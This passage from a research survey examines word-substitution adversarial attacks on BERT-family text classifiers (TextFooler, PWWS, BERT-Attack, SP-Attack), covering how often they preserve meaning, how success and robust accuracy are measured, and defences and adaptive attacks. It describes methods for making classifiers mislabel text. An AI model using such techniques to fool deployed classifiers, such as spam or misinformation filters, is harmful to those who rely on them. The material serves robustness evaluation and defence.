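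Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call a successful attack valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. Suppose that a share q of single swaps is acceptable and that the swaps in a text are independent of each other. A text with i swaps is then valid with probability qⁱ. For q = 0.24 that gives 24% for one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. The overall estimate averages over the number of swaps that the attacks really made:

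P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks with i swaps. The answer is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the source of the claim that 96 to 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is doubtful, but argue that it makes their estimate generous, partly because readers are likely to judge a text with several changes more harshly than each change alone. The estimate could also be too low, because acceptable swaps probably cluster in texts that depend on words with close synonyms. Suppose that 40% of swaps are acceptable in half of the texts and 8% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 3.2% of the texts with three swaps would be valid, more than twice the original figure. In the extreme case, where a text's swaps are either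 all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% would be valid.

The sample is also small. With 100 swaps, a measured share of 24% is compatible with a true share of about 16% to 33%. The range of 96 to 99% is therefore a rough calculation, and an actual measurement would require ratings of whole texts. But the conclusion that most of these attacks are invalid by this standard doesn't depend on independence, because even in the extreme case three quarters of TextFooler's three-swap texts would fail.

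### Why the checks let bad swaps through

To find the cause, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had produced against a BERT news classifier, with 26,600 replaced words. They used software to identify each original word's WordNet sense in its sentence. Only 5,398 replacements, about 20%, were synonyms for that sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, most of which made the sentence ungrammatical.

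The software can pick the wrong sense, and WordNet sometimes separates senses so close that a synonym of one would also fit the other. Some of the 75.4% may therefore be harmless. But the human ratings are also what one would expect if PWWS's synonyms often belong to the wrong sense. When Hauser and colleagues' workers saw only the two words, they rated PWWS's swaps almost as highly as TextFooler's, at 3.83 against 3.88. When they saw the words in context, they rated PWWS's swaps 2.70 and accepted just 13% of them.

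The other sources of candidates contain even fewer synonyms. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in another set of attacks, Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates by three methods. The nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. BERT's predictions included an average of 0.14 right-sense synonyms when its input contained the original word and 0.08 when it didn't. More than 27 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate these candidates, and a word can be an acceptable replacement without being listed as a synonym in WordNet. Even so, the attacks depend mostly on the later checks to reject unsuitable words.

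Word similarity is a weak check. Chiang and Lee tested whether a similarity threshold could separate right-sense synonyms from bad replacements, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.98 for antonyms, which counter-fitting deliberately pushes away, but only 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms. It scored 0.43 for other forms of the same word, so "films" tends to be closer to "film" than a real synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word form. TFAdjusted often makes such changes, and many of them are ungrammatical.

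Similarity scores from sentence encoders barely change when a few words are replaced, whatever the replacements are. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the scores were about as high as for synonyms. Replacing ten words with random common words still left an average score of roughly 0.80. The attack in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* exploits this weakness by searching for antonym swaps that keep the score as high as possible.

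LanguageTool misses many errors too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's reported rate of new grammatical errors is zero only because Morris and colleagues measured it with LanguageTool, which they had also used as a filter.

### A changed meaning with the same label

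Synonym substitution attacks are better at preserving a text's correct label than its meaning. If the correct label stays the same but the classifier changes its prediction, the classifier has made a mistake, even if the text now means something slightly different.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, reports a survey of 378 people on more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, some original and others altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the correct sentiment label, compared with 88.78% of the originals. The paper stresses that people put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but the attacks account for about 17 points of that, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the originals. For four attacks, including TextFooler, the difference from the originals was not statistically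 significant.

The table shows the four attacks that appear in both human studies. Hauser and colleagues used news texts and Yelp reviews, while the survey used film and Yelp reviews.

| Attack | Single swaps accepted in context (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the correct label (survey) | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
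| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.7 |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order. Readers classified BAE's texts as positive or negative with close to chance accuracy, which is consistent with BAE choosing replacements without using the original word as input. Readers usually gave TextFooler's texts the same label as the originals, even though they thought the meaning had shifted.

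Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, give an example of how this happens. In a review containing the phrase "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The target model, a BERT relative called RoBERTa, then labelled the review positive. Human raters gave its sentiment the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. "Neatest" is not a synonym for "dullest", but the classifier still got the review wrong. Across the 170 IMDB reviews in the study, 93% of TextFooler's successful examples and 82% of BAE's kept their sentiment. BAE's figure was far higher than its 55.4% in the survey. The IMDB reviews were much longer than the survey texts, so a few bad swaps were less likely to change the overall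 sentiment.

In tasks such as fact-checking, changing a single word can make a true claim false. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions and can also delete them. It succeeded essentially every time against an adversarially trained RoBERTa fact-checking model, and the altered claims averaged 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Fazla and colleagues entered the attack in a competition that Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran on misinformation detectors, where at least two people judged each pair of texts, according to CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*. The judges classed only 7% of the altered claims as keeping their meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as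 nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the deletions caused much of the nonsense, so the 30% figure may not apply to attacks that only substitute words.

Readers also notice the swaps, at least in short texts. Participants in the 2023 survey thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, against 21.4% of the originals. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because it gave equal weight to lightly and heavily altered texts, and suspicion rose with the number of changed words. Changes are harder to detect in long texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that readers of full research papers did no better than chance at telling which ones BERT-Attack had altered. Even when they knew that a paper contained changes, they found the right paragraph only 8% of the time. This isn't evidence that the changes preserved the meaning.

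### How strict the checks should be

Hauser and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues about the problem but object to their thresholds. A cut-off set where people agree on average also discards every acceptable swap that scores lower, and the workers in their own study accepted some of those. In ten attempts that Morris and colleagues picked at random, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. One attack lost under the stricter rules changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

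TFAdjusted's success rates of 5.3% to 13.9% could therefore be too low, because the attack never tries some fair swaps, or too high, because they include attacks that use ungrammatical verb forms LanguageTool missed. But a large part of the fall in success doesn't depend on how strict the thresholds are. When Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare every version of a text with the original instead of the previous version, without changing the thresholds, success fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 and the sentence threshold to 0.9 lowered it further, to 7.5% and 11.1%.

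Some valid attacks remain. Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowd workers attack the same 170 reviews by hand, one word at a time, with instructions to keep the meaning and the grammar. The workers could see how the classifier responded to each change. They fooled it on 48.8% of the reviews, and independent raters found that 58% of these successes, or roughly 28% of all the reviews, kept their sentiment. These took an average of only 10.9 queries each. The workers often failed to preserve the meaning even though they were trying to, which shows how hard the task is. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) later analysed the sentiment-preserving examples and found that the human swaps were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every automated attack except the genetic one.

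Another reply is that an attacker may not care whether the text reads well. Chen and colleagues collected datasets for security tasks and built an attack from simple rules to imitate what real attackers do, and they argue that it has more practical value than the elaborate methods. But a scam message that no longer makes its false promise is useless to the scammer, so this reply works better against complaints about clumsy wording than against complaints about lost meaning.

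An attack success rate of 5% to 14% under strict checks is much less alarming for a defender than 90%, but it is still a problem if an attacker can submit many different texts.

### Using random swaps as a defence

If attacks succeed largely because they use strange words, training BERT on such words may be enough to protect it. Hauser and colleagues tested this with a two-part defence. During training, they used the gradient to find the words that mattered most to the model's output, up to 40% of each text. They replaced each of these with a random word that had a similarity of at least 0.5, favouring less similar words because attacks do too, and trained on both the original and the altered text. This form of data augmentation doesn't require running an attack.

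The other part works when the classifier is in use. The program makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces a random 40% of the words in each, adds up the model's scores over the copies and outputs the label with the highest total.

| | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's success, ordinary BERT | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| With augmentation | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| With augmentation and voting | 3.9% | 4.4% |
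| Clean accuracy, ordinary BERT | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Clean accuracy with both parts | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Augmentation takes much less computing time than adversarial training, which generates real attacks as the model learns. On AG's News, augmentation took five and a half hours and adversarial training took 160, but adversarial training reduced TextFooler's success rate further, to 34.5%. On Yelp, augmentation did better than adversarial training, which left the success rate at 59.5%, but Hauser and colleagues had stopped the adversarial training early to save computing time.

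The voting results need more caution because TextFooler attacked the model without the vote, and Hauser and colleagues then checked whether the vote restored the correct label. A real attacker would query the whole system and could search for texts that it still misclassifies after the vote. Hauser and colleagues expect this to remain difficult, because random replacements make it harder to tell which words matter, but they did not test it. The figures of 3.9% and 4.4% therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the vote, and they are not evidence that BERT itself is robust.

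### Language models as writers and judges

Researchers have begun to use large language models to choose replacements because these models can take context into account. The attack in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) ranks the words much as older attacks do, but gets its replacements from a language model. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) includes a simpler baseline that tells a language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, and tries up to twenty times to get a wrong label. As the crowd workers' results show, an instruction to keep the meaning does not guarantee that the replacements will keep it.

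Classifiers seem to cope well with replacements that fit their context and aren't chosen to cause errors. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes a method that picks substitutes to suit the whole sentence. A classifier performed almost as well on a dataset reworded with this method as on the original texts. This result gives little evidence of how classifiers would perform against an attacker who searches for substitutions that cause errors.

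Language models also serve as judges, since human ratings are slow and expensive. *LBA* (2026), which presents a label-only attack designed for small query budgets, uses GPT-4o to assess whether altered texts keep their label and whether they read fluently. GPT-4o judged that 62% of the texts altered by HQA-Attack, an older label-only attack, kept their label on one dataset and 93% on another, but that only 33% and 24% read fluently. The human studies also found that labels survived more often than natural wording did.

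*perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text for robustness tests, uses a judge to check whether its changes preserve meaning. The judge found that formatting changes always did, while word-level changes did 74% of the time. The paper reports the judge's verdict together with the edit distance, which measures how much of the wording changed, because texts that barely differ from the original are easy to approve, and a judge that approved everything would give any attack a perfect score. The similarity of text embeddings was left out because it rose and fell with the judge's verdict and so added no independent information.

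## How attack success and robustness are measured

Researchers calculate an attack's success rate in different ways, so the same outcome can appear as 80% in one paper and 72% in another.

### The measures and an example

A test set contains N texts. The classifier labels R of them correctly, and the attack changes its label for F of those. For P of the N texts, it has also been proved that the classifier gives the correct label under every allowed substitution. The table shows the four measures calculated from these counts for an invented test set of 1,000 texts.

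| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | R / N | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| After-attack accuracy | (R − F) / N | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |
| Attack success rate | F / R | 720 / 900 = 80% |
| Certified accuracy | P / N | 110 / 1,000 = 11% |

The attack skips the 100 texts that the classifier already gets wrong, but they still count as errors in the after-attack accuracy. That accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), which here is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

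Some papers divide F by N instead of R. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the success rate as clean accuracy minus after-attack accuracy, which is F / N and gives 72% in the example. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) defines it over all test examples when introducing the method, but over only the correctly labelled ones in the experiments, so that clean accuracy does not distort the results. If a classifier gets only half of its texts right, F / N cannot exceed 50%, even if the attack flips every one of them.

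A reader can work out the denominator of a success rate if a paper gives the model's accuracy before and after the attack. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 94.5% to 19.1%, with a success rate of 79.6%. Dividing the fall of 75.4 points by 94.5 gives 79.8%, which is close to the reported rate, so the denominator must have been the number of texts BERT classified correctly before the attack.

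Three other measures describe a single altered text, and papers report their averages. The share of words changed is the number of positions where the new word differs from the old one, divided by the number of words in the text. The similarity score is usually the cosine

u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u and v are the lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces for the two texts. The query count is the number of texts that the attack submits to the target model. In the invented hotel review used earlier to explain TextFooler, the attack changed two of nine words, or 22%, and made 15 queries.

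If researchers average the share of words changed over successful attacks only, they leave out the texts on which the attack failed. An attack that stops early on difficult texts then appears to change less of each text than one that persists. An average similarity score can also reveal problems that the attack's own checks missed. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler's altered news items had an average similarity of only 0.57 to their originals, although each substitution had passed a much stricter check.

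The choice of similarity measure can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages* (Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks on AG's News. A sentence encoder rated TextFooler's texts the most similar to their originals (97.9%) and those of TextBugger, which also misspells words, the least similar (96.5%). A model that estimates whether one text follows from another ranked TextBugger first (93.3%) and TextFooler last (68.8%). The encoder's scores were bound to be high because the researchers had already used the same encoder to reject any candidate below 90%.

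### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Success rates from different papers on synonym substitution often fail the first condition because the attacks follow different rules.

TextFooler's success rate depends heavily on the limits placed on its substitutions. Jin and colleagues' figures for BERT on film-review sentences imply a success rate of about 87%. Yang and colleagues ran the attack on the same kind of sentences, but they allowed five candidates per word instead of 50, took them from a different source, and let at most a quarter of the words change. Their success rate was 33.8%. Each team also fine-tuned its own copy of BERT, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about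 50 points.

To compare defences fairly, Li, Xu and colleagues set four limits for every attack: a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84, at most 50 candidates per word, a maximum share of words changed, and a maximum number of queries. Because some attacks will change every word if necessary, they capped the share of words changed at 30% for news items and 10% for the longer IMDB reviews. They capped queries at 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average news item. TextFooler used an average of 317 queries, so this limit can rarely have mattered.

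Tighter query limits can change which attack looks best. *BufferSearch* (2023) presents an attack that found several times as many adversarial examples as TextFooler and PWWS when all three were limited to few queries. A comparison can still be unfair when the query budgets are equal. *TextHacker* (2022) compares attacks at 500 and 2,000 queries, and notes that attacks with access to confidence scores have a much easier task than those that receive only labels.

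Text length affects several measures, including the percentage of words changed. Yang and colleagues' attack changed 11.8% of the words in film-review sentences and 2.9% in IMDB reviews. The lower percentage amounted to more words, about 4.5 per review compared with two or three per sentence.

Small samples add random error. For a success rate s measured on R attacked texts, the 95% margin is roughly

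1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / R)

At a success rate of 80%, that is 2.6 points for 900 texts and 7.8 points for 100.

### A success rate of 93.75% and one of zero

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, a success rate of 93.75%. RoBERTa kept all of its accuracy under attack, but the details of the tests do not support the paper's conclusion that it is exceptionally resilient.

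The BERT result comes from 100 film-review sentences with two possible labels. BERT labelled 48 correctly, and the attack flipped 45 of those. Guessing would score about 50%, and the BERT of Devlin and colleagues scored 93.5% on the same task, so this copy had apparently not learned it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would do against a classifier that works. At such a low accuracy, the success rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing by the 48 correctly labelled sentences gives about 94%, while the first formula that Gidatkar and colleagues give divides by the whole test set, which gives 45%.

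RoBERTa was tested against a different attack, BERT-Attack, on only 20 texts. It labelled seven correctly, and the attack flipped none of them. An attack with a true success rate of 35% would still fail on all seven with probability 0.65⁷, or about 5%, so the result does not rule out an attack that works about a third of the time. The count of seven is also uncertain, because RoBERTa's clean accuracy is 35% in one table and 20% in another, which would mean only four texts were attacked. The description of the set-up also lists RoBERTa with a question-answering dataset, not the film reviews.

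In a closer comparison, BERT-Attack flipped all seven texts that BERT had labelled correctly, but none of those that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. If both models were tested on the same texts, chance is unlikely to explain this difference. But a classifier that gives every text the same label cannot be flipped, and it could easily score 35% on 20 texts with two labels. A breakdown of RoBERTa's predictions by label would show whether it did this. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, both TextFooler and BAE fooled a working RoBERTa classifier.

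Gidatkar and colleagues also treat the 240 queries per attempt as computation that RoBERTa needs to be robust, but the attacker makes those queries, so a high count means the classifier is harder to attack. Their figures show that TextFooler can make a poorly trained BERT misclassify nearly all of the few sentences it gets right. The figures can't be used to determine whether BERT or RoBERTa is more robust.

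### Bounds on true robustness

Robustness tests aim to measure robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed substitution. A successful attack shows that a text does not belong in that share, but a failed attack doesn't show that it does, since the attack may have missed an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy, the share of texts still labeled correctly after the attack, is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy. Even in a careful test, it depends on how effective the attack is as well as how robust the classifier is.

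Certified accuracy errs in the other direction. Jia and colleagues point out that their certificate is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Their method considers a wider range of outputs than the allowed texts can really produce, so it may fail to certify a text that is in fact robust. This gives

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy.

In the invented example, the classifier is robust on 110 texts and not robust on 820. Its robustness on the other 70 is undecided, so its robust accuracy is between 11% and 18%. These bounds hold only if the proof and the attack use the same texts and candidate sets.

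The upper bound can be very loose. Yang and colleagues ran three searches on the same BERT model with the same candidates and limits. On film-review sentences, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded 33.8% of the time. SemPSO, which improves a whole population of texts, succeeded 60.7% of the time, and their own search, which keeps several promising texts at each step, succeeded 65.0% of the time. With TextFooler alone, the upper bound on the share of correctly labelled sentences that were safe would have been 66.2%, but their own search lowered it to 35%. Morris and colleagues had found a gap of only a few points between greedy and genetic search. The gap may be larger here because a greedy search with five candidates per word has few ways to recover from a bad choice.

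Yang and colleagues measured robustness exactly for small numbers of swaps by checking every possible combination. BERT kept the correct label under every possible single swap for 80.0% of the 200 film-review sentences in their sample. This share fell to 60.0% for up to two swaps, 43.5% for up to three and 32.5% for up to four.

Because of these bounds, low accuracy under attack is more conclusive than high accuracy. In tests by Jia and colleagues, an attack reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on IMDB to 8%, which shows that the model is not robust to their substitutions. If a defended model keeps 80% accuracy, it may be robust, or the attack may have been weak.

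Yang and colleagues' random substitutions measure something else, the share of a text's variants that get the correct label. To choose the number of variants, M, they used a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. The estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

M > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of sampled variants, M, must be about 4,800 to keep the error within 2.5 percentage points with 99.5% confidence, so the researchers drew 5,000. But if one variant in 100,000 gets the wrong label, 5,000 draws have a 95% chance of missing every such variant.

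### Attacks designed around the defence

A defence can also raise after-attack accuracy by disrupting the attacker's search, without removing any adversarial examples. To detect this, researchers use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, created a sham defence to demonstrate the problem. They divided the classifier's score for each label, lₖ, by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

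pₖ = exp(lₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

Changing the temperature doesn't change which class scores highest, so every prediction stays the same. But a very low temperature pushes the classifier's confidence close to 100% on almost every text. Deleting or replacing a word then barely changes the confidence, so TextFooler has little to guide its search.

The adaptive attacker finds the temperature that best fits the probabilities to a set of labelled texts and runs TextFooler on the rescaled scores. The attacker then submits the resulting texts to the original classifier. The table shows the results for DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on film-review sentences.

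| Classifier | Clean accuracy | After ordinary TextFooler | After adaptive TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | not needed |
| The same, with confidence raised | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

DDi-AT is a published form of adversarial training, and one step in its training accidentally made the model overconfident. Nearly all of its apparent robustness disappeared under the adaptive attack. Raina and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include at least this recalibration, which takes little compute.

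The adaptive attack has to suit the defence. For example, an attack on Hauser and colleagues' defence, which takes a vote over altered copies of the text, would have to query the result of the vote.

### What changes in an inflected language

Most of these measurements were made on English text, where words have few forms. In Ukrainian, nouns and adjectives change their endings with case, number and gender, so substituting a synonym in its dictionary form usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. *Precision vs. Perturbation* (Mudryi and Ignatenko, 2025) adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian and tested them on three classifiers for each of three tasks.

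No counter-fitted embeddings exist for Ukrainian, and ordinary embeddings listed "not good" and "bad" among the 15 nearest neighbours of the word for "good". The researchers therefore gave TextFooler a synonym dictionary of 15,000 entries and used software to put each candidate into the right form. For BERT-Attack, they turned off the step that builds long words from pieces, because it rarely produced valid words. They then checked 100 examples for each task and attack by hand. The table gives the range of accuracy losses across the three classifiers, and the share of replacements rated good in both meaning and grammar.

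| Texts | Average length (words) | Points lost, TextFooler | Points lost, BERT-Attack | Rated good, TextFooler | Rated good, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25 | 28–40 | 11–13 | 51% | 40% |
| News headlines | 11 | 11–15 | 20–27 | 38% | 36% |
| Telegram posts | 83 | 33–37 | 19–25 | 38% | 42% |

The largest drop in accuracy, from 76.3% to 36.0%, corresponds to a success rate of 53%. Fitting the word forms mostly worked, since only 5% to 9% of TextFooler's replacements had faulty grammar. The main problem, as in English, was that replacements changed the meaning. For example, TextFooler changed Formula 1 "teams" to "commands", a synonym for another sense of the same Ukrainian word. One of BERT-Attack's ten most damaging replacements changed the Lviv region to Donbas, which may help explain why BERT-Attack did well on headlines. Mudryi and Ignatenko say BERT-Attack made the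 best replacements overall, but their own ratings were higher for TextFooler on two of the three tasks.

They also tried 3,600 of the successful texts on GPT-4o, which the attacks had not targeted. Its accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 15.0 points. The abstract gives the range as 6.9 to 15.0, which omits TextFooler's weak result on headlines. The paper also lists one classifier's clean accuracy on headlines as 98.8% in two tables and 88.6% in another, so TextFooler lowered it by either 26 points or 15. It states a limit of 200 queries but reports averages of more than 330 for Telegram posts.

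The study has no matching English test, so it cannot show whether inflection makes classifiers easier to fool. Walkowiak and colleagues compared languages under one similarity filter and found no consistent effect. On sentiment, TextFooler lowered scores by 19.7 points for the English classifier, 9.7 for the Polish one and 22.6 for the Czech one. The datasets and models also differed between languages, so these gaps may have little to do with grammar.

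### What a sound evaluation reports

To let readers interpret and compare its results, an evaluation should report:

- the number of texts sampled, labelled correctly, attacked and flipped, with their average length and how the researchers chose them
- the clean accuracy, next to what the same model normally achieves on that task
- what the attacker can see, where the candidates come from, and the four limits that Li, Xu and colleagues fixed
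- human ratings for a random sample of the successful texts, and the success rate that remains after removing the invalid ones
- the accuracy left after several different searches, counting a text as a survivor only if all of them fail
- for a defence, at least one adaptive attack
- certified accuracy or an exhaustive check on the same texts and candidate sets, where the model is small enough or the number of swaps low enough
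- the variation between several fine-tuned copies of the model.

If the researchers also publish the altered texts, others can apply a stricter standard of meaning without having to repeat the attack.

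## Why one changed word can flip a prediction

Even a careful evaluation only measures how often a classifier fails, not why. Several explanations exist, and they differ on whether more training text, a larger network or a different kind of training would help.

### Words that happen to go with a label

Suppose "definitely" happens to appear more often in the positive reviews of a training set than in the negative ones, while "certainly" appears equally often in both. A classifier trained on these reviews will treat "definitely" as mild evidence of a positive review. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" then pushes a negative review towards the wrong label without changing its meaning. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* to argue that a large vocabulary makes such accidents inevitable.

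They consider neutral words, which are equally common in texts of both labels. Suppose that each makes up a share p of the text, and that the training set has D words, half under each label. The logarithm of the ratio between a word's two observed frequencies then varies around zero with a variance of about

σ² = (4/D)(1/p − 1).

Out of V neutral words, the expected number whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold γ by chance is

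V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. (Kuleshov and colleagues drop the factor of 4, which gives a lower bound.) Take 20,000 neutral words that each make up one word in 100,000, and call a word misleading if it is at least twice as frequent in the positive texts. With a million words of training text, about 2,700 of them would be misleading. With ten million, about five would be.

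This weakness does not require a deep network. Naive Bayes is an old method that adds up one number per word. When Kuleshov and colleagues attacked it, its accuracy fell from 97.1% to 15.1% on spam and from 88.0% to 44.5% on Yelp reviews. Random word replacements left its accuracy at 97.7% and 86.8%, respectively.

Two of their other results suggest that chance correlations are only part of the cause. They trained four models on the same Yelp reviews, so the models should have learned many of the same chance correlations. But texts altered to fool one model lowered that model's accuracy by 43 to 62 points and the other models' accuracy by only 4 to 14. The attack also worked on DNA, where some changes to the sequence leave the resulting protein the same. Such changes cut the accuracy of an LSTM that recognises mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%. DNA has only four letters and the training set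 had 100,000 sequences, so chance correlations with single letters are very unlikely to have misled the model. It must have relied on longer patterns, some of which may be real features of mouse genes.

### How many texts one word can flip

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that many successful attacks changed only one word, including 49.2% of TextFooler's successes on film-review sentences and 17.0% on AG's News. The same words also kept recurring. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

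They therefore measured how often each of the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary can flip a prediction. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of correctly classified texts that have at least one position where substituting that word changes the predicted label. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all text-word pairs with no such position, which equals one minus the average κ.

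Trying every word at every position took 197 GPU hours for AG's News and 115 for the film reviews. A faster method masks one position at a time and uses the gradient there to estimate the effect of every possible word, much as the gradient attack by Wang and colleagues does for synonyms. It tests the most promising replacements on the classifier and stops after a fixed number of failures in a row. It then tries words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label. The method can miss flips but doesn't report false ones, so it slightly overestimates ρ, giving 91.5% instead of the exact 90.9% for AG's News and 86.4% instead of 83.8% for the film reviews.

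The exhaustive search found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the film reviews. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) incorrectly describes this as 0.1% of the words accounting for almost half of all flips. On film reviews, the average word could flip 16.2% of the texts (its κ), so 30 of the 30,000 words would account for less than 1% of the flips even if each of them flipped every text. Flips are spread across nearly the whole vocabulary, so removing the old word probably matters as much as choosing the new one.

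SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built from these measurements, replaces a single word in a text, trying only the 50 words with the highest κ as replacements. It keeps results that a sentence encoder rates at least 0.8 similar to the original, favoring fluent ones. It flipped 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. Human raters judged that 87% of the altered news texts and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler.

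These words are not chosen as synonyms, and κ and ρ ignore meaning. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" counts as a flip, even though the correct label may have changed too. A sentiment classifier with a perfect ρ would therefore be faulty.

Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist such changes, using a method called SP-Defense. In half of each training batch, one word of each text is replaced by a word chosen, using the gradient, as likely to do the most harm. The other half mixes original texts, texts with one word replaced at random, and texts with a word at a random position replaced by one that is more than 2.7 times as frequent under some other label. The table shows SP-Attack's success rate before and after this training.

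| Texts | BERT before | BERT after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 82.7% | 33.7% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 61.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 68.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.2% | 68.4% |

The average fall is 30.4 percentage points for BERT and about 21 for DistilBERT, which did not improve on the MR reviews. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in every case. The defence also lowered the success rates of the TextFooler, BAE and CLARE attacks in 20 of 24 comparisons. The SST-2 figures are less informative because this copy of BERT scored only 80.6% there without an attack, far below BERT's usual accuracy.

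On the MR reviews, BERT's ρ rose to 99.8% for texts it had trained on but only to 83.1% for new ones, which means much of the protection did not carry over. Even a high ρ can leave most texts exposed, because ρ averages over all words, while an attacker needs only one word that works. SP-Defense combines several kinds of altered text, so its overall success does not show how much of the problem comes from words correlated with a label.

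### Rare words

Near-synonyms of common words are often uncommon. In one attack by PWWS, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" became "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa changed its label from positive to negative. A classifier has few examples to learn from about what "odoriferous" implies about a film, so its output for such a text may be unreliable.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compares how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training set. The table shows typical counts for IMDB, calculated from the paper's average log-frequencies. RoBERTa's accuracy without an attack was 93.4%.

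| Attack | Count of old word | Count of new word | RoBERTa's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging synonym, random positions | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 670 | 40 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 990 | 80 | 41.0% |

Every attack replaces common words with much rarer ones, but so does picking synonyms at random from a thesaurus. In the first two rows, the new words are almost equally rare, yet the damage differs by 46 points. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to fool RoBERTa, and the attack also has to pick rare words that push the prediction towards the wrong label.

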